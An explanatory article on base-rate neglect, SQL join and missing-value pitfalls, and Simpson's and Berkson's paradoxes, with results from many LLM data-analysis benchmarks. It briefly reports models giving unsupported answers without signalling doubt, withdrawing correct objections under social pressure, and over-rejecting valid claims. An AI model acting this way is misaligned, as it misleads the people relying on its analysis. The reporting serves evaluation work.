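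*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compared 294 people with two older models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025 version). Each model gave 420 sets of answers about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. When Vitali and Banaji put each model's own figures into Bayes' theorem, its updated estimates were close to the result, about as close as people's were.

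This is weaker evidence about base rates than it looks, because in at least 99% of trials the models said that no nurse performs surgery. If so, whoever performed the surgery is certainly the doctor, and the base rate doesn't affect the answer. The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude estimated the shares of doctors and nurses first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%, but when those questions came last, its median answer was 95%.

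The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a second finding. Both models gave low ratings to a person who said that, of a man and a woman who had each performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a seven-point scale for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji see an inconsistency, because the models' own answers had used the same kind of reasoning. But if no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman must both be doctors, and the person is wrong. The low ratings for accuracy, at least, are then consistent with the models' answers about nurses. A version in which some nurses perform surgery would better test whether models give low ratings for using base rates about men and women.

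The newest model in these studies is GPT-5, from August 2025. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked it in November 2025 to judge the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in various states in the 2020 election, using the profiles of 553 people who had done the same task. Its probabilities were more coherent than theirs. Its figures for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%, and it never rated a combination of two events as more likely than both of them separately, whereas some people did. Coherence doesn't rule out base-rate neglect, though. Someone who says that the cab was Green with 80% probability and Blue with 20% is coherent but has ignored the proportions of Green and Blue cabs.

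### From puzzles to tables

Working from data can be easier than solving the puzzles. An agent with one row for each of the 1,000 people in the disease example doesn't need Bayes' theorem. It can select the 98 people who tested positive, count the nine who are ill and divide nine by 98. The rows already include the base rate, as did the experience of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's physician. A model that fails the taxicab problem might therefore answer correctly from a complete table, as long as it selects the right group. For the software company, this means selecting the buyers and counting the heavy users among them. The puzzles barely test this choice, because the experimenter has already turned the records into percentages.

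The puzzles are easier in another way, because the writer states the base rate in the text, usually in the opening sentences, and a model only has to use it. Vitali and Banaji left the models to supply their own figures, but still asked for each one in turn. An agent working from a table isn't reminded that it needs a base rate. It may have to look up the number of buyers in another table, or find out that someone assembled the rows with equal numbers of ill and healthy people.

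People are bad at noticing that a base rate is missing. Bar-Hillel describes a 1973 experiment in which Hammerton gave people a typical base-rate problem without the base rate, and they showed no sign of noticing that it had no answer. The nearest evidence for models comes from school mathematics. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. The last three gave acceptable answers to about 98% of ordinary word problems, but all five did clearly worse when they had to consider whether the question made sense. Even o3 answered 29% of the nonsensical problems as if they made sense. These problems weren't about base rates, but the gap suggests that a high score on complete problems is a poor guide to how a model will handle an incomplete one.

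A correct answer to the taxicab problem therefore shows that a model can use a base rate it has been given, but is little evidence that it will look for one. If an agent has only the records of the 500 heavy users, it can correctly report that 80% of them bought the upgrade. To work out what percentage of buyers are heavy users, it would have to realise that another 1,600 buyers are missing from its table.

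## How the wrong rows enter an agent's computation

The code an agent writes can drop records or count them twice, even when the original data is complete. Database software rejects a query that names a nonexistent column, but it runs a query over the wrong cases normally because it has no information about which cases the user meant. When Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 write queries for 100 questions in 2026, 84 of the queries ran but only 20 returned the right result.

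### Missing values and unmatched rows

Suppose the help desk keeps its 1,000 tickets in a table with a column called `satisfied`. The column holds 1.0 for a satisfactory rating and 0.0 for an unsatisfactory one, and it is empty for the 600 tickets that nobody rated. An agent might answer the manager's question with one line of SQL, the standard language for database queries:

```sql
SELECT AVG(satisfied) FROM tickets;
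```

The result is 0.8. `AVG` adds up the values that exist and divides by the number of those values, which here is 400. This is how SQL defines the function, so the software has no reason to warn anyone. A person who checks the query sees the whole tickets table and no filter. Two extra counts would reveal the gap:

```sql
SELECT AVG(satisfied), COUNT(satisfied), COUNT(*) FROM tickets;
```

This version returns 0.8, 400 and 1,000, because `COUNT(satisfied)` counts filled cells and `COUNT(*)` counts rows.

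Some datasets use a code such as −1 for a missing value, and the code may enter the calculation as if it were real data. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) used data from people surveyed repeatedly over many years to test models that researchers can run on their own machines. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, labelled a set of missing incomes 1 instead of −1. Its scripts ran without warnings, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the mistake. If an agent made the same mistake with the help desk's unrated tickets, the satisfied share would rise to 92%. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced data that gave the correct coefficients in all six test regressions.

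The ratings may also sit in a table of their own, with one row per rating. The agent then has to join the two tables, which means matching their rows by ticket number:

```sql
SELECT AVG(r.satisfied)
FROM tickets AS t
JOIN ratings AS r ON r.ticket_id = t.ticket_id;
```

A plain `JOIN`, also called an inner join, keeps only the tickets that have a rating, so it drops the 600 unrated tickets and the result is again 0.8. A `LEFT JOIN` would keep all 1,000 tickets and leave the missing ratings blank, but `AVG` would skip the blanks and still return 0.8. The choice of join matters more when the agent reuses the joined table for another question, such as what share of tickets the staff closed. Every rated ticket was closed, so the share computed from the inner join is 100%.

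| Joined table | Rows | Satisfied, according to `AVG` | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `JOIN` | 400 | 80% | 100% |
| `LEFT JOIN` | 1,000 | 80% | 70% |

The software can't treat unmatched rows as an error, because an analyst who wants only rated tickets would write the same join. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) presents a method for finding faulty joins from the table definitions alone, before any query runs. The method can identify only which joins might lose rows, because the actual loss depends on which records have a match. Yan and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's inner join ran normally but dropped a whole year of data.

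### Rows counted more than once

Joins can also duplicate rows. If the agent joins the rated tickets to a table of messages, a ticket with five messages appears five times. Suppose each of the 320 satisfactory tickets has two messages and each of the 80 unsatisfactory ones has five. The joined table then has 640 satisfactory rows and 400 unsatisfactory ones, and the satisfaction rate falls from 80% to 62%. If every ticket had the same number of messages, the rate would still be 80%, although totals would be too high. In practice the duplication is probably uneven, since customers whose problems take longer to resolve are likely to write more.

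In a sales reporting example from Karayannidis, one table records revenue for each customer, sales channel and date, and another records units sold for each customer, product and date. Joining the tables on customer and date matches every channel with every product. A customer who used two channels and bought three products in a day gets six rows, which triples the revenue and doubles the units, so revenue per unit comes out 50% too high. Engineers often test such queries on small samples. If each customer in the sample has one channel and one product per day, the join creates no duplicates and the figures are right.

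A filter meant to prevent duplicates can fail too. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a set of 210 data engineering and analysis tasks, traces one such failure through three stages of processing. A table of advertising accounts should have had one row per account marked as current, but account A001 had two. The next query correctly kept only current rows, so it counted the account's spending twice, as 20,000 instead of 10,000. The final table put average spending per account at 17,500 instead of 12,500.

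A join with no matching condition causes the most extreme duplication. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to place two top-five rankings side by side. It instead paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned 25 rows. A reader expecting five rows might notice 25, but would be less likely to notice duplication in a table of several thousand.

Some tables already contain duplicates when an agent receives them. Government statistics, for example, often list men, women and the total as separate rows. If an agent adds up a column with 480 men, 520 women and a total of 1,000, it gets 2,000 people and calculates the share of women as 26% instead of 52%. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 211 sets of questions about government open data. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when working as an agent, with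 39% of the sets fully correct, closely followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 32.4% of its errors, the Gemini agent had failed to apply a condition that the question left implicit. Double counting of total rows was a common example, but the 32.4% also includes other missed conditions.

An agent may use the wrong rows even when the data clearly labels them. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had already answered correctly and changed the tables in twelve ways that did not affect the right answer. Adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations caused more wrong answers than any other change for each of the eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

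### Sources and rows the agent never reads

One DAComp task required agents to select job postings by education requirement. The data had a column for the requirement, but some postings gave it only in the free text of the job description. One agent filtered on the column without searching the descriptions, so it analysed only 9,073 of the 11,838 records in the target population (77%). Lei and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models available in 2025, but don't say which one made this error.

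The paper concludes that the omission invalidated all of the later analysis, although leaving out about 23% of the postings can't have shifted any percentage by more than about 23 points. Employers who describe requirements in prose may well offer different jobs from those who fill in a form. The agent's output didn't show that any postings were missing, and its sample of 9,073 looked large enough to trust.

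Agents can overlook whole files in the same way. In some of the government datasets that Hasegawa and colleagues used, each year had its own table, and only the accompanying documentation gave the year. Choosing the wrong table caused 4.3% of the Gemini agent's errors. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors who reviewed agents' work found that some agents had read only the most obvious document and concluded that the information wasn't available. One agent looked at a custom schedule of shipping cutoffs when the details were in the full shipping log. This failure is at least visible to readers, who can ask where the agent looked when it reports that something is unavailable.

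Even when an agent opens the right table, it often looks at only the first few rows before writing code, then filters on the values it saw there. If the first ten tickets all have the status "closed", the agent may filter on that word and miss the tickets that another team marked "resolved". Yan and colleagues point out that only a complete list of a column's values can show that a value is absent.

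Hasegawa and colleagues varied what the models saw before writing code. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31% of the question sets correctly when given the first ten rows of each table, 27.5% when given up to 200 rows, and 36% when given a compact summary of every column, including the categories it contained. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller differences. These scores reflect every kind of mistake, not just bad filters, but they suggest that a summary of the whole column helps more than a longer preview.

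Data services can cut off results without notice. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested agents on an artificial database of 415 people. The researchers later found that broad queries returned only 50 records, and because of the database's storage order, these were always the records that best complied with the rules under study. The agents could not reach the records that would have tested them, and the researchers had to discard 45 runs.

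The same audit found the opposite fault, in which the database ignored field names it didn't recognise. A query meant to filter the records returned all 415, and the agent took them for the filtered set. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a similar fault in a commercial people-search service, which discarded a company-size range because the range was in the wrong format. The service reported success and returned 160,884 records, most of them from companies outside the range.

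### Correct rows that count for too much or too little

An agent can use all the right rows and still give some of them the wrong weight. Suppose two staff members handled the 400 rated tickets. One received ten ratings, all satisfactory, and the other received 390, of which 310 were satisfactory. An agent that averages the two staff members' rates gets about 90%, because it gives the ten tickets as much weight as the 390. An agent in DAComp made a similar mistake with sales channels when it took a simple average of unit prices instead of weighting them by revenue, as the task required.

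Many queries that run without error seem to count the wrong unit. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system that checks table and column names against a live Oracle database. These checks cut execution failures to 13 queries, but another 174 ran and returned wrong results. By the paper's estimate, 60–70% of these wrong results came from grouping or aggregating the data at the wrong level, and 15–20% came from dropping or reversing a filter. Checking names can't catch such mistakes, because every table and column in the query exists.

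Surveys need weights because some people are more likely than others to end up in the sample. Each respondent's weight is roughly the number of people they represent. For example, a survey might include 500 city residents, who each represent 300 people, and 500 rural residents, who each represent 100. If 20% of the city respondents and 40% of the rural ones lack health insurance, a plain average gives 30%. The weighted figure is 25%, because each city respondent represents three times as many people. The plain average correctly describes the 1,000 respondents, but not the population. The weights are stored in an ordinary column, and software can compute an average without them.

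In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) of Mathematica, a US policy research organisation, tested whether models could handle such data. They wrote 35 questions about individual records from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Some asked for population estimates and others asked about cause and effect. In one condition the models could run Python code on the data, and in the other they had neither the data nor a way to run code. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) summarise the results in an article of the same title. The condition without code was mainly a check on whether the models had memorised the answers, and the errors there were often large enough to change a decision maker's conclusion. With code, accuracy on the descriptive questions ranged from 75% to 92%, depending on the model.

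ChatGPT 5.1 with code answered every causal question correctly but got some population estimates wrong. Problems with weights or filters could explain this pattern, but Nigenda and colleagues don't report how many errors came from missing weights, and they also blame poorly labelled variables and unclear documentation. The study is therefore better evidence that agents sometimes get population estimates wrong than that they forget the weights.

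### Filters in long sessions

All of these mistakes can happen in a single request. A long session adds another, because the agent's working environment keeps its variables from one request to the next. Suppose the manager's third request is about billing tickets only, and the agent runs this line of Python:

```python
tickets = tickets[tickets["topic"] == "billing"]
```

From then on, the name `tickets` refers only to billing tickets. If the manager later asks for the satisfaction rate across all tickets, code that uses `tickets` will run normally and return the rate for billing. The agent can also drop a filter it should have kept. If the manager asks it to leave out spam for the rest of the session, it might later reload the original file and bring the spam back.

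Xu and colleagues designed *LongDS-Bench* to test whether agents keep track of such changes. Its 68 tasks contain 2,225 requests, or turns, and are based on analyses published on the data-science site Kaggle. Some turns change a definition for the rest of the session, some change it for one answer only, and others go back to an earlier version. In a 36-turn task about Netflix, turn 18 uses a different cutoff for film length without changing the default, and turn 24 uses scores as they stood at turn 12. On average, the earliest turn that a request depends on is 11.3 turns back.

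Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the five models tested in 2026, with an average of 48.45%, followed by GPT-5.4 (43.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (41.6%), Kimi K2.6 (39.7%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (32.0%). Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last. Session length may not be the only reason, since later turns also tend to build on more earlier results, which would make them harder at any point. The models got 44% of turns right when the turn introduced something new, such as a group of users or a metric, but only 22% when it returned to an earlier version.

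Xu and colleagues define a state-management error as selecting, updating or restoring the wrong version of the analysis. A leftover billing filter would be an example. In a cascade error, the agent handles the current request correctly but relies on a wrong result from an earlier turn. If the agent reports the billing rate as the overall rate in turn 5 and compares that figure with last year's in turn 9, the turn 9 mistake is a cascade error. Together with failures to recall earlier information, these two types made up from 52% of a model's errors (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6), and cascade errors were the largest group. The definitions cover formulas and metrics as well as filters, so only some of these errors involve the wrong population.

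The agents also took about four fewer steps per request late in a session than early on, which Xu and colleagues think may make early mistakes harder to catch. In another test, with GPT-5.4, they cleared all stored variables once during each session but kept the conversation. This slightly helped sessions that had gone badly or moderately well without clearing, and clearly hurt those that had gone well. That fits the idea that faulty leftover variables cause some of the errors. But part of the pattern could be chance, because sessions that went unusually badly the first time would tend to improve on any second run.

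### Why agents settle on convenient rows

Agents use the wrong rows partly because the easiest code often covers the narrower population. `AVG(satisfied)` is the shortest query that seems to answer the manager's question, but it leaves out 600 tickets, and finding that out takes an extra step. Human analysts use the same functions and can make the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't need an explanation specific to language models. It would be more revealing to know whether agents stop when the data can't support an answer.

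Shi and colleagues tested whether models notice when a question lacks information it requires or contains contradictory information. A model scored 1 if it declined to answer or asked for clarification and gave the right reason for doing so. It scored 0.5 if it noticed a problem but answered anyway, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.5 averaged 24%, and the other seven models averaged between 6% and 15%. The average score was 16.5% for missing information and 0.5% for contradictions.

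Shi and colleagues suggest that models have a "path-following bias". Once a model finds code that runs, it tends to continue without checking whether the data support the result. In about three quarters of the failures they examined, the model gave an unsupported answer with no sign of doubt. In some others, it identified the problem but continued anyway. The auditors in *FinancialAuditBench* also noticed that agents tended to avoid leaving items open.

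The path-following bias only describes what models do, but experiments with different instructions help a little to explain why. Shi and colleagues found that warning models about possible problems in the data improved their scores considerably, although the scores remained low. In the study of failed data services, telling models that they could answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers. Models can therefore recognise some of these problems but often don't act on them unless prompted to. This is only indirect evidence about convenient rows, because the models weren't choosing between an easy subset and a complete population that was harder to reach.

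A common conjecture is that training teaches models to produce a number rather than refuse or ask the user a question. Developers often reward a model when its answer matches a reference answer, so a guess sometimes earns the reward, while a refusal or a question may earn nothing. The conjecture is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by training the same model with and without such a reward.

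Training could also directly favour the wrong rows if the reference answers are wrong. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) found reference queries that failed to exclude missing values, used the wrong joins, or counted the same user more than once. A model rewarded for matching those queries would learn denominator errors as correct answers. How much these faulty queries affect the rows that agents choose is still a guess.

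## When pooling or selecting groups reverses the answer

An agent can count every row exactly once, apply the right filters, and still mislead by comparing overall rates. An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the groups it covers. If *w* is a group's share of all cases and *r* is its rate, then

overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

with one term for each group. Two overall rates can differ because the group rates differ or because the shares do. If the shares differ enough, a hospital that does better than another for every kind of patient can do worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, trace the first description to Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899.

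### Kidney stones

In 1986, the urologist C. R. Charig and colleagues compared treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded for 78% of patients, and a newer method that removes stones through a small puncture succeeded for 83%. But among patients with stones of similar size, open surgery had the higher success rate.

| | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
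| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Large stones are harder to treat with either method. They made up 75% of the surgery cases but only 23% of the puncture cases, which lowered surgery's overall success rate.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two influences in 1955. Let *w* and *r* be a group's share and success rate under surgery, and *w′* and *r′* the same for the puncture method. Then

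gap = Σ ½(*w* + *w′*)(*r* − *r′*) + Σ ½(*r* + *r′*)(*w* − *w′*),

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from different success rates, and the second is the part that comes from different cases.

For the kidney stones, the average share is 51% for small stones and 49% for large ones. Surgery's success rate was 6.4 points higher for small stones and 4.3 points higher for large ones, so the first sum is 0.51 × 6.4 + 0.49 × 4.3, or about +5.4 points. The average success rate was 89.9% for small stones and 70.9% for large ones, and the share of large stones was 52.3 points higher among surgery cases, so the second sum is 0.523 × (70.9 − 89.9), or about −9.9 points. The two sums add up to the overall gap of −4.6 points (5.37 − 9.94 = −4.57 before rounding).

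The first sum also shows that if both methods had kept their success rates for each stone size but treated the same mix of 51% small and 49% large stones, surgery would have succeeded for 83% of patients and the puncture method for 78%. This is the reverse of the published figures.

Averaging the two sets of shares is a convention. Using only the surgery patients' mix of stones gives +4.8 and −9.4, and using only the puncture patients' mix gives +5.9 and −10.5. Surgery has the advantage in each case, but an analyst who reports one of these splits should say which mix it uses. Surgery may not have caused the advantage, because patients with stones of the same size may have differed in other ways.

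The 78% and 83% are accurate for the two groups of 350 patients. Using them to choose a treatment for someone with a large stone is a reference class error, because most of the puncture patients had small stones.

### Admissions at Berkeley

In 1973, the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the figures in 1975 and found no general pattern of departments favouring men. Across the six departments with the most applicants, women were more likely than men to apply to those with low admission rates.

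| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four departments and a slightly lower one in the other two. Their overall rate was 14.2 points lower than men's. Kitagawa's formula splits this difference into +3.6 points from admission rates within departments and −17.8 points from where people applied. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did.

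The +3.6 is weak evidence that departments favoured women. All of it comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, and the differences in the other five departments almost cancel out.

The 30% and 45% show that women who wanted to do graduate work at Berkeley were less likely to get in. The university could have contributed to this by funding fewer places in the subjects that women chose. But these are the wrong figures for judging whether admissions committees treated women worse, because committees don't control who applies to their department.

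### Why the counts can't settle whether to pool

In 1981, the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick gave an example in which the same counts support opposite decisions. In one version, the counts show how many patients recovered with or without a treatment. In the other, they show how many plants of a white variety and a black variety gave a high yield.

| | Treated patients, or white plants | Untreated patients, or black plants |
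|---|---|---|
| Men, or tall plants | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women, or short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

For the patients, we should compare within each sex. Men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and more of them took it, so the treatment looks better overall than it is. Both men and women did worse with it, so a doctor should not prescribe it.

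For the plants, we should use the overall rates. White plants tend to grow tall, and tall plants yield more. A farmer who plants the white variety gets the extra height and can expect a high yield from 50% of plants instead of 40%. Comparing only plants of the same height would ignore one of the main advantages of the white variety.

Lindley and Novick explained the difference by asking which past cases a new case resembles, and avoided causal language. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later argued that the difference is causal. Sex can influence who takes a treatment, but a treatment can't change a patient's sex, whereas a plant's variety partly determines its height. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, comparing within groups gives the effect of a treatment if the treatment affects none of the grouping variables and those variables block every path by which common causes link the treatment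 to the outcome.

A confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome, while a mediator is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. Stone size is a confounder if doctors considered it when they chose the treatment. At Berkeley, the department is a mediator because an applicant's sex can influence the choice of department, but not the reverse. The right comparison at Berkeley therefore depends on whether the question is about the committees' decisions or women's overall chances of admission.

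Teng and Lin describe a US job training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more within both the Black and non-Black groups. Black people enrolled more often and had lower incomes to begin with. Because enrolment cannot affect ethnicity, comparing participants with non-participants within each group is better than pooling the groups, though other confounders may remain.

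### When the narrower group misleads

Grouping can also create a relationship that doesn't exist in the population. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) defines a collider as a variable influenced by two or more causes. Selecting cases by a collider's value typically makes its causes look related even if they are independent. This effect is often called Berkson's paradox. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) credits its discovery to Joseph Berkson, a Mayo Clinic physician and statistician who described it in 1946, although the geneticist Sewall Wright had written about it in 1921.

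Suppose 10% of 10,000 people have disease A and 10% have disease B, and the two diseases are unrelated. Then 100 people have both, 900 have only A, 900 have only B and 8,100 have neither. Half of the people with only one disease go to hospital, along with three quarters of those with both and 1% of those with neither.

| | Whole population | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| People with A who also have B | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 75 of 525 (14%) |
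| People without A who have B | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 450 of 531 (85%) |

A patient without disease A must be in hospital for some other reason, and here that reason is usually disease B. An analyst with only the hospital's records might therefore mistakenly conclude that A protects people from B.

The 14% is still the right figure for a doctor who wants to know how likely a hospital patient with A is to have B as well. Hospital patients are the right reference class for that question, and the 10% for the whole population is too low. The narrower class misleads only when someone uses it to judge how the two diseases are related, which is another reason to reserve Reichenbach's rule for single cases.

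An agent can select on a collider by dropping rows with missing values. Suppose help desk customers are more likely to rate a ticket if the problem was serious, and also if they waited a long time. If the agent drops the unrated tickets, serious problems may appear to have shorter waits among the remaining 400, even if seriousness and waiting time are unrelated across all 1,000. Survivorship bias is a similar mistake, in which the analyst sees only the cases that lasted long enough to be recorded.

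### Tests with CausalPitfalls

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) predict in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that language models will make errors like Simpson's paradox when data consist of groups within groups, but they call this prediction exploratory. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test with a benchmark called CausalPitfalls. Its 15 challenges include one on Simpson's paradox and one on Berkson's paradox. Each has five datasets of more than 500 rows. The data are simulated, so the true causal effects are known.

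Each challenge also has five versions of its question, with fewer and fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The middle version mentions only "relevant confounders", and the hardest just asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered under two prompting methods. With direct prompting, they read the raw data and answered without running code. With code-assisted prompting, they saw the column names and ten sample rows, wrote Python code, and interpreted its output. GPT-4o graded the answers using a rubric. Three doctoral students in statistics also graded 150 of the answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the available points.

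The scores below are shares of rubric points, not shares of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Simpson's paradox, direct | Simpson's paradox, with code | Berkson's paradox, direct | Berkson's paradox, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 47% | 76% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 62% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 47% | 7% | 18% |
| Average of ten models | 31% | 41% | 11% | 17% |

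Du and colleagues combine the two challenges into a single score for confounding, on which o4-mini got 41% when answering directly and 62% when using code. Code helped the stronger models most, probably because it is hard to compare rates within groups by reading hundreds of rows. Some of the smallest models did worse with code, which often failed to run.

Every model in the table scored lower on Berkson's paradox, but the rubric for it is demanding. Full credit required the model to identify the collider, state that the two causes are independent, propose a valid correction and conclude that there is no real association. A model that only warned that hospital data can't answer the question would have lost points, even though that warning is useful.

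Scores fell sharply when the hints were removed. Across all 15 challenges, o4-mini's score fell from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest with direct prompting, and from 57% to 33% with code. GPT-4.1's score fell from 58% to 20% with code. Grading may explain part of the drop, because the easiest question explicitly asks for items that can earn points, such as adjusted rates. But the hardest version is the most realistic, because ordinary users rarely name the confounder.

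### The Dutch research grants

Du and colleagues also gave models real data on Dutch research grants and asked whether the data showed a bias in favour of men. Men won 290 of 1,635 applications (17.7%) and women 177 of 1,188 (14.9%). Some models attributed the difference to gender and others to Simpson's paradox. Du and colleagues consider both answers wrong. They argue that women did not apply disproportionately to the more competitive fields, and that the differences within fields are consistent with chance. The gap in medical sciences was statistically significant when tested alone, but with nine fields there is a 37% chance of at least one such result even if no field is biased.

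The first part of their argument is doubtful. Women sent 56% of their applications to the social and medical sciences, which had the lowest success rates, while men sent only 41% of theirs. By Kitagawa's formula, the choice of field accounts for about 1.1 points of the 2.8-point gap, and different success rates within fields account for the other 1.7.

The data still don't show Simpson's paradox in the usual sense, because women did better in four fields and worse in five. Answers that claimed a full reversal were wrong, though it would have been correct to say that the choice of field explained part of the gap. The statistician Casper Albers argued in 2015 that these data were a case of Simpson's paradox, so the models may have been repeating a published argument. The case is better evidence that models draw firm conclusions from noisy differences than that they can't recognise the paradox.

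Models can also be too quick to reject valid claims. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested models on 454 short cases, some of which contained traps such as confounding, colliders and Simpson's paradox. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims about associations. A model that rejects valid claims this often can still do well on a test that contains only traps. Under social pressure, models also withdrew many of their correct objections to flawed claims.

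### Newer models

None of the newer tests repeats CausalPitfalls with current models. The closest, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), gave agents a simulated production system whose output had dropped and up to 15 experiments to find a fix among about 25 controls. In some systems, the recorded data pointed in the opposite direction from the true effect. In others, a selection mechanism had filtered the records, as in Berkson's paradox.

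| Model | Reversed direction | Filtered records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39% | 50% |

Each figure is the share of systems for which the recommended fix achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement. The Opus figures cover 60 systems of each kind, but the figures for the GPT-6 models come from three attempts at each of six systems, so 56% is only ten successes in 18 attempts. An agent that failed may also have read the data correctly and found the right control, but set it to the wrong level. Across all nine kinds of system, a simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them fixed 51% of systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra (53%).

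In a separate set of tasks, Chen and colleagues asked questions that named the comparison to make. Nine of the 17 models reached at least 96% accuracy with at least one agent design. As in CausalPitfalls, models did much better when the question specified what to look for, although the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

The wording of the question also matters in ordinary data analysis. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in real tables and asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how certain columns affected an outcome. With Python, the models answered 51.0% of the questions correctly when the wording was technical and 32.8% when it was in business terms, although the tables and correct answers were the same. These questions weren't about reversals, but a manager who asks which treatment or team is better will probably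 also use business terms.

*CausalGame* (2026) compares how well AI agents perform with and without selection bias in their data. The agents try to design drones that survive, which requires working out why the surviving drones survive, according to MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* When the researchers removed the bias, the average survival rate for models working as agents rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. Submitting the initial design unchanged gave 49.0%.

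Models seem to handle colliders better when someone describes the causal structure to them. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) gave models and people problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. If the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is absent should make the other more likely. For the same reason, a hospital patient without disease A is more likely to have disease B. Most models made this adjustment more strongly than people did. A model may therefore apply the principle when given the causal structure but fail to apply it to a table it is analysing.

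*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes some tasks in which an agent reads a description of a situation and must list the variables that an analyst should not hold fixed. GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks that had a single right or wrong answer, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.8. But the published scores combine several kinds of task, so they don't show how often either model would have conditioned on a collider.

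### Searching a table for reversals

Software can look for Simpson's paradox automatically. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) defines the paradox in a form that a program can test. The program takes two groups that differ in one column, such as treatment, and splits both by a second column, such as stone size. It reports a paradox if the first group has the higher overall rate but does no better than the second at any value of the second column, with ties allowed on only one side of the comparison.

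The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of columns. A table with ten columns of four categories each has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, possible groups, because each column can be fixed at one of four values or left open. Many of the reversals found are duplicates. If a table lists both the name and the code of each department, every reversal by name appears again by code. Yang and colleagues found that between 20.3% and 47.8% of reversals in real datasets were redundant in this or a similar way. Their algorithm groups the duplicates and can handle millions of records.

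A strict definition misses some important cases. Yang and colleagues mention Berkeley as an example of the paradox, but the six departments above don't meet their definition, because men did slightly better in departments C and E. To detect cases like this, a program would need a looser rule, such as comparing the overall gap with the average gap across departments. Looser rules also pick up more reversals that are due to chance, especially when groups are small.

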